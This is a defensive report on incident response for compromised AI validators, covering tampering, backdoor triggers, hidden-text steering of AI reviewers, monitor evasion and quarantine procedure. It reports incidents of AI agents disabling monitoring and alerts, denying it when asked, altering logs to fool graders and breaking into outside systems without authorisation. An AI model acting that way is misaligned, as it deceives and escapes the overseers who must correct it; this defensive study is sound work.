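# Incident response for compromised AI validators: quarantine, evidence, backups and notification

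## What an AI validator is and how it can be compromised

An AI validator is an AI system whose verdict decides whether other work goes ahead. Companies now let AI systems write software, answer customers and operate computers. These systems produce more work than people can read, so companies use another AI system to review it and approve or block it. A validator is compromised when it no longer gives the verdicts its operator intends, whether because of tampering, manipulation through its inputs or a hidden defect. The operator then needs incident response, a practice from computer security that involves containing the problem, finding out what happened, restoring service and notifying those who need to know.

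No AI laboratory seems to have published an account of replacing a compromised validator, so the evidence has to come from partly similar cases: conventional security scanners that attackers took over, such as the open-source scanner Trivy, safety controllers in industrial plants, the AI incidents of 2026, published response frameworks, and experiments.

### The validator in its pipeline

A validator checks work from a submitter, which may be a person or a machine. For example, a coding agent may propose a change to a program, a customer may type a request to a chatbot, or an agent may ask to run a command on a server. The validator reads the submission and returns one of three verdicts: approve, block, or escalate to a person. Separate software, called the gate, acts on that verdict by merging the change, showing the reply or running the command. Because the two are separate, an operator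 can remove all of the validator's authority by changing the gate, without touching the validator.

Three forms of AI validator are common. A code reviewer reads proposed changes to software and decides whether to allow them into the main codebase, and it can usually take minutes over each change. A content classifier checks users' messages to a chatbot or the chatbot's draft answers, and has only a fraction of a second because the user is waiting. An agent monitor reads AI agents' commands and messages, and sometimes their written reasoning, and stops an agent or alerts a person when something looks wrong.

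A gate may receive no trusted verdict because the validator has crashed, its vendor has an outage, or the operator has switched it off. Depending on its configuration, the gate then either holds the work (fails closed) or lets it through (fails open). Neither setting is safe in general. A code pipeline that fails closed stops every release, perhaps including the one that would repair the fault. A pipeline that fails open keeps running without protection, and an attacker who knows this only has to disable the validator, which may be easier than fooling it. A monitor that reads an agent's log after the agent has acted always fails open, whatever the operator's written policy, because the action has already happened.

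### Four causes of bad verdicts

**Tampering** is a change someone makes to the validator's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its prompt (its standing instructions), its configuration or the software it runs in. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project under the standards body OASIS, gives an example that applies directly to validators. It describes a backdoor in which a secret trigger phrase makes an AI system classify harmful content as safe. Tampering can also leave the weights unchanged. A quietly raised blocking threshold, or a gate that treats escalations as approvals, does the same damage, and checking the model file would not reveal it.

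Tampering can also happen upstream of the operator. In *SoK*, a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) at Australia's CSIRO count datasets, weights, software libraries, cloud services and update channels as parts of one AI supply chain. They warn that when many operators build on the same model, one upstream compromise can reach all of them at once.

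**Steering** manipulates a validator's judgement through the material it is judging, without changing the validator itself. A language model takes in its instructions and the text it is judging as one stream, and it can treat part of that text as instructions. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a published demonstration against ChatGPT in which text urging acceptance, placed in the appendix or metadata of an academic paper, biased the AI-written peer review. The AI reviewer was effectively acting as a validator. Steering is hard to diagnose because the next paper, without the hidden text, may get a sound review.

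A validator can also be compromised by a **defect or disposition of the model itself**. Nobody has broken in or changed the files the developer shipped, but the model has learned something other than what its operator wanted. Thapa and colleagues describe one version, goal misgeneralization, in which a system behaves correctly in training and under normal conditions but pursues a different effective goal when conditions change. A validator with this defect might be lenient towards a kind of code that its tests never included. A more serious possibility is a settled tendency to let certain work through, such as work by other copies of the same model. Every copy of the validator would have the same defect.

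The last cause is an **ordinary fault or an unannounced vendor update**. Accuracy may decline as the incoming material drifts away from the training data, a software bug may cut off the second half of long submissions, or the vendor of a rented validator may put a different model behind the same service. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends logging the model's name and version with every call so that operators can notice an unauthorised swap, but this only catches a vendor's change if the vendor also changes the name or version.

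An ordinary fault is not a compromise in the sense used here, but it is on the list because nobody can tell the two apart on the first day. At that point the operator has a suspect validator, meaning one that is under investigation but not yet known to be compromised. The early steps therefore have to make sense under all four explanations.

The later steps depend on the type of compromise. Restoring a clean copy from storage repairs tampering if the copy predates the tampering and the intruder did not reach the storage. It does not prevent steering, because the restored copy is just as vulnerable to hidden instructions, and it does not fix a defect that was in the model from the start. After a vendor update, the operator may have no earlier version to restore.

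### Why this incident is unlike others

The Coalition for Secure AI, in its announcement of the framework, describes the usual response to a data breach as isolating the affected systems, analysing the logs, patching the vulnerability and restoring from backups. A compromised validator disrupts that routine in several ways.

The running example in this report is an invented company with invented numbers. Its coding agents propose 40,000 changes a day. An AI validator reads them all, blocks 200 and approves the other 39,800, ignoring escalations for simplicity. The company's human reviewers can handle 300 changes a day, and a backup validator, prepared and tested in advance, can handle 10,000.

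| Invented example | Changes per day |
|---|---|
| Proposed by coding agents | 40,000 |
| Blocked by the validator | 200 |
| Capacity of the human reviewers | 300 |
| Capacity of the backup validator | 10,000 |

If the validator begins to approve one class of dangerous change, and two such changes arrive each day, daily blocks fall from 200 to 198. The validator still responds promptly and its error log is empty, whereas someone would have noticed a crash within minutes. The company also can't use the figure of 200 to work out how many bad changes there are, because it covers only the changes this validator blocks, presumably some of them by mistake, and nobody knows how many bad changes it misses.

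Suppose the company does find out. It has to worry about the future and about everything the validator approved during the exposure window, the period in which its verdicts cannot be relied on. One day of that window puts 39,800 approvals in doubt, which the human reviewers would need about 133 days to read. Meanwhile, those changes are running, and other changes depend on them.

If the company switches the validator off and the gate fails closed, 40,000 changes a day stop. If the gate fails open, they all go through, including the 200 or so that the validator would have blocked. The human reviewers could easily read those 200, but they have no way to tell which ones they are. At full capacity, the backup and the reviewers together cover 10,300 changes a day, about a quarter of the total, so the company has to hold the other 29,700 or let them through unread. Taking an infected laptop off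 the network doesn't force this choice, because the laptop wasn't protecting anything.

(There is a further twist in critical infrastructure. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI-driven protective systems can amplify a disturbance as well as dampen it, when an adversary exploits the boundary at which the model changes its decision or when several protective systems react to one another. They add that empirical evidence on such cascades remains sparse.)

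### The response cycle, and its version for AI

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), better known as SP 800-61 Revision 3, is the standard American guide to incident response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) announced the final text on 3 April 2025, replacing the August 2012 edition, and tied it to the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. According to the Coalition for Secure AI, the revision stopped treating incident response as a linear series of steps. Preparation and learning now run alongside the response, and lessons from one incident feed into policy and protection before the next.

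The middle column below summarizes how the coalition's framework adapts each function to AI systems. The right-hand column is this report's extension of the idea to a validator.

| Function | For AI systems generally | For a validator |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Set policy and roles, such as who may put new weights into production | Settle who may switch it off, and whether the gate then fails open or closed |
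| Identify | Keep inventories of datasets, models, prompts and dependencies | List every gate that acts on its verdicts |
| Protect | Encrypt stored models, restrict access, filter inputs and outputs | Guard the prompt, thresholds and gate as closely as the weights |
| Detect | Monitor and keep records | Give it known-answer tests, cases whose correct verdict the operator already knows |
| Respond | Swap in a safe snapshot, revoke leaked keys, remove the root cause, coordinate disclosure | Quarantine it (remove its authority and connections, keep it intact for study) and fail over to the backup |
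| Recover | Restore or retrain from a trusted baseline and test before full release | Re-check past approvals and test it before it returns to service |

The coalition divides its guidance into four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity. The document's cover is dated 27 October 2025. An inner page gives the approval date as 27 October 2026, which is almost certainly a misprint, since the copyright notice is also dated 2025.

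The framework covers basic language-model applications, systems that retrieve documents before answering, and agents. It sorts incidents into five domains (data, model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction). It includes a passage on forensics, a table of roles and six sample playbooks, which are step-by-step workflows in a format that software can execute. The playbooks deal with poisoned training data, prompt injection (steering, in the terms used here), two ways of planting false records in an agent's memory or knowledge base, manipulated tags in a retrieval system, and the theft of cloud credentials.

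None of the six is for a compromised validator. The framework does include AI judges, but as detection tools. The coalition suggests using language-model classifiers to spot suspicious interactions and recommends "LLM-as-a-Judge" metrics, which are scores that one language model gives to another's output. It also calls for strong security controls on all monitoring that relies on language models, and warns investigators that AI forensic tools can themselves become targets. Both points are right, but neither covers what an operator should do after such a tool has failed.

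Adding a seventh playbook would not fully fix the omission, because the existing ones depend on a working detector. Five of the six start with a detection step, and the workflow ends there if the detector finds nothing. The detector in the prompt-injection playbook is a "Prompt Sanitizer". If an attacker had compromised it, the workflow would end with no incident reported. The temporary containment measures proposed by the Coalition for Secure AI include stricter content filters, which are also validators. An operator can adapt much of this material, including the advice on rollback, evidence and staged recovery, but cannot rely on it as written.

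The coalition's scope also leaves a gap, because it covers only security and excludes safety, among other topics. That scope plainly includes tampering and steering, but arguably not a validator that lets bad work through because of its own disposition, with no attacker involved.

### How much priority the field gives to response

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), a field-wide agenda, ranks response frameworks and playbooks third among the most cost-effective priorities. They had the fourth-highest raw score, but the list omits the higher-scoring audit protocols because they were already on the list of the most important areas. Response frameworks and playbooks did not make the importance list. They scored 11.50 on a scale from −10 to 100, compared with 35.20 for tenth place.

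The two results fit together once the formula is in view. The authors computed

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1)).

Playbooks have a cost-effectiveness score of 1.00, so the denominator is about 11.5. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield a model's weights while the model runs, scores 42.73 for importance and 0.02 for cost-effectiveness, which implies a denominator of roughly 2,000. So the panel thought playbooks moderately useful and cheap to produce, in an area where the authors found little existing work.

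These are the opinions of a small group. Fourteen people rated importance at a workshop, and seven others estimated effort. One rater can also shift an average noticeably, because the highest mark counts as 100 and the second-highest as only 10. A single top mark among fourteen raters adds about seven points. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming and audits. The paper's disclosure lists several recommendations that could enlarge the company's market, but response playbooks are not among them.

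Gekker and colleagues also claim that existing response frameworks largely do not cover attacks on model integrity, manipulated inputs and misalignment incidents. This seems too strong for manipulated inputs, because the coalition had published a prompt-injection playbook nine months earlier. The agenda does not cite it. The claim looks right for misalignment, where the model's own disposition is at fault.

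In the August review, Thapa and colleagues describe AI incident playbooks as still nascent. They list assurances that infrastructure operators need and research prototypes often lack, including procedures for quarantining a model, safe fallback, audit evidence, and clear authority to decide during an incident. They did a structured reading of the literature, and they caution that their source counts measure how much has been written about a problem, not how often it occurs. The list still matches what the invented company would lack on the first morning of an incident: a way to take the validator out of the path, something to replace it, records of what it had approved, and a person with the authority to hold 40,000 changes.

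## Detecting a compromise and deciding when to act

Somebody has to suspect the invented company's validator before the company can take it out of the path, and a compromised validator may show no outward sign. Trivy, for example, kept producing normal-looking output while attackers controlled it. Saul (2026), who manages the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers through security incidents, advises companies to write down beforehand how each AI system fails, including where a compromise can hide behind "normal" behaviour.

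Possible signs of a compromise include a changed file or setting, a failed test, a disagreement with another validator, and harm in work the validator has already approved. Checking for only one of these signs misses problems that the others would reveal.

### Checks on files and settings

An integrity check compares the running validator with a record of the one the operator approved. The operator computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint that changes if any byte of the file changes) for the weights, the prompt, the configuration and the gate's code, stores the hashes where the production system can't write to them, and recomputes them every day. The check takes little compute. Many of its false alarms will come from authorised changes that nobody recorded.

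Fingerprinting the weights catches tampering that happens after approval, but it misses steering, which changes no files, and any defect already in the model when the operator took the fingerprint. A company that rents its validator can't fingerprint the weights.

The check also has to cover the monitoring system and its alerts, as well as the model. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts during two coding tasks, as Ghaffary (2026) reported in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*, which relays The Verge, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed the monitoring integration from a user's code because the reference it was working from had no monitor. Another agent, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, suppressed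 automatic alerts to the security team, citing an earlier instruction not to send that team messages.

On these accounts, neither agent altered the monitor's model, so a fingerprint of the weights would still have matched. A useful check would have covered the connection between the monitor and the code, and the route by which alerts reach people. Asking the agent did not help, because Astra denied removing the monitoring when the user asked.

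Records need the same protection. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI writes in its technical report, published that August, that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to fool the automated graders, which are validators in the sense used here. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. But agents read credentials belonging to the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool, so an operator shouldn't assume that its detection systems are out of reach. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga concludes that the system an agent acts on should keep its own log, and that investigators should treat the agent's account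 of itself as an unverified claim.

### Known-answer tests

In a known-answer test, the operator adds an unmarked case to the validator's ordinary work and compares the validator's verdict with the known correct one. The gate has to discard the case whatever the verdict, or a dangerous change that the validator wrongly approved would go into production.

These tests measure behaviour, so they work without any theory of what went wrong. A lowered threshold, a vendor's silent model swap and a gradual decline in accuracy can all show up as missed cases. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, an account of a NIST workshop held in May 2026, lists prompt injection and changes in model behaviour among the things that conventional network, device and identity monitoring may not capture. It also notes that AI systems can give different outputs under similar conditions.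 One wrong verdict is therefore weak evidence of a problem, so the operator has to count misses over many cases.

Testing a validator on ordinary cases cannot rule out a fault that appears only in special ones. For example, a validator with a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase will pass every test that lacks the phrase. Even an accidental weakness can stay hidden for a long time. If it affects one submission in 10,000, an operator who tests fifty randomly chosen ordinary cases a day will come across an affected one about once every 200 days. A model consistently disposed to let certain work through might also learn to recognise the tests, especially if the operator reuses them.

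In July 2026, OpenAI found that its pre-deployment tests had missed behaviour that appeared during monitored use of a long-running model, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*. It had paused internal use of the model over safety failures. According to Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*, OpenAI then replayed scenarios in which the model had misbehaved to test its updated safeguards. They caught significantly more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI classed the remaining failures as low severity.

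OpenAI later did the same with the Hugging Face intrusion. In the replay, the expanded monitoring alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The result is encouraging, but this was about the easiest known-answer test OpenAI could have set, because it had studied the incident for weeks and had already tuned the monitors it used for its retrospective reviews to that kind of behaviour.

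In a new incident on 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside service, and the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. OpenAI then investigated further and found other cases of the same kind. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring had not given all of them the severity OpenAI expected. In some, the agent's failure to get the information it was looking for had been mistaken for evidence that it never got out. The monitoring had therefore partly detected these cases, but their severity was misjudged.

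### What one alarm is worth

Say the invented company gives its validator fifty known-bad changes a day. A sound validator misses 5% of them, or 2.5 on average. A compromised one misses 20%, or ten on average. The company has to choose how many misses will set off the alarm. If the cases are independent and the validator misses each with probability *m*, the chance of at least *k* misses is

P(at least *k* misses) = Σ (from *j* = *k* to 50) C(50, *j*) × *m*^*j* × (1 − *m*)^(50 − *j*),

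where C(50, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases out of fifty. Putting in 5% and then 20% gives these results.

| Alarm sounds at | Chance of catching a compromised validator that day | False alarms when it is sound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 misses | 98% | 10.4% of days, about 38 a year |
| 6 misses | 95% | 3.8% of days, about 14 a year |
| 7 misses | 90% | 1.2% of days, about 4 a year |
| 8 misses | 81% | 0.3% of days, about 1 a year |

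The company picks six. The alarm then catches about 95% of compromises, but most alarms are false if compromises are rare. Suppose the validator is compromised on one day in 1,000. Over a million days of testing, the alarm sounds on about 952 of the 1,000 compromised days and about 37,700 of the 999,000 other days. Only 952 of the roughly 38,700 alarms are real, so the chance of a compromise after one alarm is just under 2.5%.

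Most alarms in ordinary security work are also false positives. The alarm is still useful because it raises the probability of a compromise about twenty-five times (95% divided by 3.8%). A second independent alarm multiplies the odds by about twenty-five again and brings the probability to roughly 39%. If the retest is clean, the probability falls to about 0.13%, close to where it started.

To be independent of the first test, the second needs fresh cases, preferably from a different source. Running the same fifty cases again will mostly repeat the first result, and if several have wrong labels, both alarms will be false for the same reason.

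Adding cases helps more than refining the threshold. With 200 cases a day and an alarm at twenty misses, the company would catch this compromise more than 99.9% of the time and have about one false alarm a year. After a single alarm, the chance of compromise would be roughly 27%. The extra cases would add very little work for a validator that already reads 40,000 changes, but somebody has to write them and keep them secret. Operators have little official help with such choices. NIST (2026), drawing on three workshops and a literature search, recorded repeated calls for guidance on monitoring AI systems after deployment.

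All of this assumes a validator that has become worse at catching every class of dangerous change. In the running example, it approves only one class, which normally accounts for two of its 200 daily blocks. If the fifty cases mirror what it normally blocks, its overall miss rate rises only from 5% to about 6%, and the alarm goes off on 7 or 8% of days, compared with 3.8% for an uncompromised validator. Nobody would notice the difference for months. Testing and counting each important class separately fixes this, but only for classes somebody has thought of.

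### Disagreement with a second validator

A second validator can examine real submissions, including kinds that test designers didn't foresee. The company's backup is idle until it has to take over, so it could read 10,000 of the 39,800 approved changes each day. That sample would include at least one of the two dangerous changes on about 44% of days. If human reviewers read 300 approvals at random, their sample would include one on about 1.5% of days, or once in 67 days.

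The backup validator has to recognise the change as dangerous. If both validators come from the same base model, they may have the same blind spot, which would make their agreement weak evidence that they are right. Disagreement is more informative, but it doesn't show which validator is wrong.

An obvious next step is to give several tools' outputs to an AI investigator and let it decide which to trust. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, tested this in an October experiment. The cases were network traffic records from the corrected version of a public 2017 laboratory dataset, and each was either benign or one of five kinds of attack. Four detectors judged each record. Two were near-perfect classifiers, one was a simple rule-based system with 99.3% accuracy, and the last was a weaker anomaly detector with 81% accuracy that could only answer "benign" or "anomalous".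 The investigator, a small open-weight language model, saw the four outputs with their stated confidence and either named the kind of traffic or abstained and passed the case to a person.

Zhang then corrupted one, two or three of the detectors so that they all gave the same wrong answer, reporting attacks as benign and benign traffic as an attack. With no detectors corrupted, the two main models scored 97% or better. With one of the four corrupted, their accuracy fell to between 50% and 72% when they answered directly, counting abstentions as errors. With three corrupted, no unaided investigator scored above 13%.

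With one corrupted detector, the models mostly abstained, and they abstained more often as its stated confidence rose. With three, they instead adopted the false label in about half the cases, because they relied on how many tools agreed. When they followed the false label, 95% of their written explanations cited that number.

The models also performed poorly when uncorrupted detectors disagreed. On 300 such records, one of the models (Llama, with 8 billion parameters) abstained on 63%, although a simple reliability-weighted vote was at least 99% accurate. If a company that had just lost confidence in a validator used a model like this to investigate, people would still have to do most of the work.

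Zhang's remedy ignores the confidence that detectors report and gives each detector an equal vote. It then checks the leading answers against evidence the detectors can't alter, by comparing the raw traffic record with labelled past examples to find which kind it most resembles. If the vote is split or the comparison contradicts it, the case goes either to a fixed rule or to the language model, which is given the result of the comparison.

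| | One corrupted | Two corrupted | Three corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone, answering directly | 50–72% | 16–34% | 0–8% |
| Language model with the independent check | 100% | 89–92% | 84–88% |
| Fixed rule with the independent check | 100% | 100% | 80–83% |

The fixed rule matched or outperformed the language model until most of the detectors were bad. The comparison with past examples was right every time when used alone. Much of the success therefore came from having an excellent source of evidence that nobody had corrupted.

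Zhang also tested that by mislabelling 5 to 30% of the past examples. The comparison's accuracy fell to between 90% and 59%, and the remedy repeated its mistakes even when all four detectors were uncompromised. Counting the comparison as a fifth vote worked better when at most one detector was compromised, but the remedy still worked better when two or more were. To pick the better method, an operator would have to know roughly how many of its detectors were compromised, which is what it is trying to find out.

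The dataset is also old, the corruption did not adapt to the defence, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters, so a frontier model might weigh the evidence better. The detectors classified traffic, which is easier to check than whether a software change is dangerous. The result is still evidence against settling a dispute between validators by majority. The invented company could get independent evidence by running the disputed change in isolation or having a person read it. If its two validators disagreed as rarely as Zhang's honest classifiers, on 0.67% of cases, the backup's 10,000 readings would produce about 67 disputes a day, well within the reviewers' capacity of 300.

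### Harm found downstream

Sometimes the first sign of a compromise is the damage it causes, such as a breach reported by a customer or an outage that an engineer traces to a change the validator should have blocked. Investigating the damage can expose faults that every earlier check missed, including a hidden disposition or a backdoor whose trigger phrase nobody knew.

Detection is usually late. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health-services portal. Mediafax reports that OpenAI identified the incident on 11 August, 54 days later. Citing Anthropic, the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar says a fabricated tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Both cases give an idea of how long unwanted behaviour by AI systems can go unnoticed, though neither involved a compromised validator. For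 the invented company, a 54-day exposure window would contain about 2.1 million approvals.

Downstream harm also doesn't show that the validator is the cause. In the example, a sound validator misses 5% of the known-bad cases, so some dangerous changes will get through in an ordinary week. A single miss is a reason to write new known-answer tests of the same kind and run them immediately, but a cluster of similar misses is much stronger evidence of a compromise.

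Monitors that work after the fact share some of this delay. In *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring can miss issues or flag legitimate activity. OpenAI adds that the monitoring runs alongside the agent's work, so the agent may complete an action before the monitoring identifies a concern, and stopping the agent doesn't undo that action.

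### The threshold for quarantine

After one alarm the company has a validator that is probably fine. Should it quarantine it anyway? Let *p* be the probability that the validator is compromised. Quarantining a sound validator has a cost *Q*, for lost work and overtime. Leaving a compromised one in place has a cost *L*, for the damage it lets through. (Quarantining a compromised validator also disrupts work, so *L* should be the extra loss from leaving it alone, after subtracting that disruption.)

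The expected cost of a needless quarantine is (1 − *p*) × *Q*, and the expected cost of leaving the validator in place is *p* × *L*. Quarantine is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *Q*,

and solving for *p* gives the threshold

*p** = *Q* ÷ (*Q* + *L*).

If a needless quarantine costs $20,000 and a compromised validator left in place costs $2 million, the threshold *p** is 20,000 ÷ 2,020,000, or about 1%. After one alarm, the probability of compromise is just under 2.5%, so the company should quarantine the validator. But the validator is sound in more than 97 out of 100 such cases, so the alarm does not justify an accusation.

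The answer depends on guesses, including how often the validator is compromised. With these costs, the company should act on a single alarm if the validator is compromised on at least one day in about 2,500, and wait for a second alarm if compromises are rarer.

The cost of a needless quarantine matters just as much. Without a backup, the company might have to hold most of its 40,000 daily changes. If that made a false alarm cost $200,000, the threshold would rise to about 9%, and one alarm would no longer be enough to justify a quarantine. A company without a backup therefore has good reason to leave a suspect validator running for longer, which is a strong argument for having a backup. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, also notes in its incident-response framework that operators who can't tell how far an AI incident extends may suspend far more of the system than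 they need to.

Saul tells companies to ask almost exactly these two questions in advance: what they can isolate without breaking production, and how much harm doing nothing would cause. The figures will be rough, but agreeing on even a rough ratio beforehand is better than debating during an incident how sure one has to be before acting.

### OpenAI's missed signals and its new rule

The Hugging Face incident is the best-documented case of an AI laboratory receiving warnings and not acting fully on them, though it did not involve a compromised validator. OpenAI had effective monitors, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company did not run them on these evaluations. The incident is relevant to validator compromises because of how people handled the alarms they did get.

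According to OpenAI's technical report, in late May an internal team saw instances of disallowed internet access and an agent using an improvised message board, where agents exchanged notes without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation and identified the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

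On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, kept its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders of the response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered, although responders had identified it eight days before the outage alert.

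The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected this on 19 July, when another security alert pointed to unusual activity, and investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day. The detection came 22 days after the June alert and nearly eight weeks after the first observation. OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have".

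"Should have" seems right. By 27 June responders knew that agents were using an unapproved channel, and pausing one evaluation would presumably have done little harm compared with what agents skilled at hacking could do. By the formula above, even a small probability of serious trouble justified a pause. Like two independent alarms, the signals could also have been stronger evidence together than separately, but only to someone who had seen them all.

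OpenAI has since changed the rule. According to the technical report, the new rule applies to alerts from OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors, which read models' written reasoning along with their actions. The most severe alerts, such as those for the violation of a critical security boundary, page responders at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams "cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes" that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI also aims to send the notification within 30 minutes after the concerning activity surfaces, so the two periods can add up to an hour.

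The important change is that, under the new rule, a severe alert stops the run unless somebody can show that it may continue. On 27 June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. When *p** is low, an operator should put the burden of proof on continuing.

On 19 July the alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. If a 30-minute rule had covered that alert and responders had been paged immediately, the pause would have been due at 12:33, about five hours before they began stopping the runs.

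In the incident of 20 September, a person began reviewing the alert three minutes after it was raised. Business Today presents this as giving the team time to investigate during the run. But the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax, and OpenAI later revised its operating procedures. Arutz Sheva's *מודל פרץ מגבלות*, citing Fortune, reports that a mechanism meant to stop the training automatically had failed and that engineers had to stop it by hand. It is unclear from these accounts whether the alert was in the most severe class. If it was, OpenAI missed its own deadline by a wide margin. A company that adopts such a rule should practise stopping a run as well as raising and reviewing alerts.

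### Separate thresholds for separate steps

American agencies have begun to recommend such triggers. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of highly capable AI. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists several, including attacking one's own monitors to test them and preparing a shutdown policy for when a monitor goes down or someone tampers with it.

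Their definition of a control incident is a poor trigger for a validator, though, because it covers only significant actions that an AI agent takes without instruction from its operator or an adversary. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies treat actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as instructed, and so outside the definition. The company won't know the cause on the first day, so its trigger has to depend on what the validator is doing.

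It also needs more than one trigger. The formula applies to any step in the response, but the losses differ from step to step, as this continuation of the invented example shows.

| Step | Cost if needless | Cost of holding back when it was needed | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fresh known-answer tests | $200 | $2 million | 0.01% |
| Quarantine the validator | $20,000 | $2 million | 1% |
| Re-check a large batch of past approvals | $400,000 | $2 million | 17% |
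| Publicly blame a vendor or employee | $1 million | $50,000 | 95% |

After one alarm, the probability of a compromise is just under 2.5%, so the company runs fresh tests and quarantines the validator. If the fresh tests set off a second alarm, the probability rises to 39%, which justifies the large re-check as well. If they are clean, the probability drops below the threshold for quarantine, and the company can consider restoring the validator's authority.

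Assigning blame requires different evidence. Missed test cases help show whether the validator is compromised, and further independent alarms could make that almost certain, but they would provide very little evidence of who compromised it, or whether anyone did. A vendor's careless update and an employee's sabotage could produce the same fifteen misses out of fifty.

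## Quarantine: taking the suspect validator out of the decision path

When the invented company quarantines a validator after a single alarm, that validator is more than 97% likely to be sound, so the procedure has to be quick to start and easy to reverse. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends first removing a compromised system's authority and connections. This works even when investigators don't know what triggers the fault or where it is.

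### The sequence

For a validator, this gives six steps.

1. Stop acting on its verdicts. An engineer changes the setting in every gate that reads them, which ends the harm from new approvals without touching the validator's own machine.
2. Hold the queue. This includes changes that the validator has approved but that have not yet gone live. If the gate fails open, the first step alone would release everything, so the company should make both changes in one action.
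3. Cut its write access and outgoing connections. A code reviewer may be able to write to the codebase as well as approve changes to it, and an intruder who controls it can send data out.
4. Revoke every credential it held or could read. A firewall rule stops this machine, but it doesn't stop someone who has copied a password and is using it elsewhere.
5. Switch off automatic restarts and updates. Hosting platforms often restart a program that stops responding, which wipes its memory and may start a fresh copy with fresh credentials.
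6. Keep the instance intact. Nobody deletes, retrains or repairs it until investigators have finished with it.

Quarantine starts at the gate because a compromised validator does most of its damage through approvals. *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) gives a different order for AI agents: revoke credentials, block outgoing traffic, freeze queues and take a snapshot. That order suits agents because they do damage by acting, but a validator without credentials can still return "approve", and the gate will still act on it.

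The company cuts connections before revoking credentials because blocking traffic can be a single change, while a revocation has to reach every system that accepts the credential. An intruder who is still connected and sees one password fail also has time to use the others. Sometimes the company has to disable restarts, the fifth step, before cutting connections, because a platform that treats an unreachable validator as a crashed one will restart it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest linking health checks to automatic quarantine or restart, but only quarantine makes sense for a suspect validator.

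Published advice conflicts on when to collect evidence. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends making forensic copies before containment. Microsoft's security blog recommends containing first and investigating in parallel, because a gap in a safety classifier can produce thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees one. If the invented company spent an hour copying before containment, its validator would approve about 1,660 more changes in that time. The company can avoid much of this conflict by making the copies between the second and third steps, when the validator has lost its authority but its machine is still untouched. If data may be leaking, the company has to cut the machine's connections before copying.

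Some cloud services make the last step awkward. Google Cloud's informal guidance sensibly advises disabling a suspect service account and deleting it only when that is safe. But to remove a compromised agent identity, it tells customers to delete the agent's instance, which destroys evidence the investigators need. Elsewhere the same guidance suggests revoking an account's roles until the investigation is over, which would be a better first step here if the platform allows it.

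The company must also decide who may start a quarantine and who may end one. In the coalition's table of roles, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and the legal team is consulted. The first two steps shouldn't wait for a lawyer, since the company can reverse them within minutes. Lifting the quarantine should be harder. *Beyond Zero* (2026), a design for company security, describes some restrictions that a user can clear by passing a challenge and others that only the security team can lift. A suspect validator's quarantine should be the kind that only the security team can lift, because a validator that recognises tests could pass the challenge.

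### Fencing

Engineers who run clusters, groups of servers that work together, have long faced a similar problem. Suppose two servers share storage and the main one stops responding. The standby can't tell whether the main server has crashed or only the link between them has broken. If the standby takes over while the main server is still running, both may write to the same data and corrupt it.

Fencing cuts off a suspect machine before another takes over. When a server in a cluster stops responding, the cluster cuts its power or blocks its access to the shared data, and starts the standby only after it receives confirmation that this worked. For a validator, blocking access is better than cutting the power, because a power cut wipes the memory.

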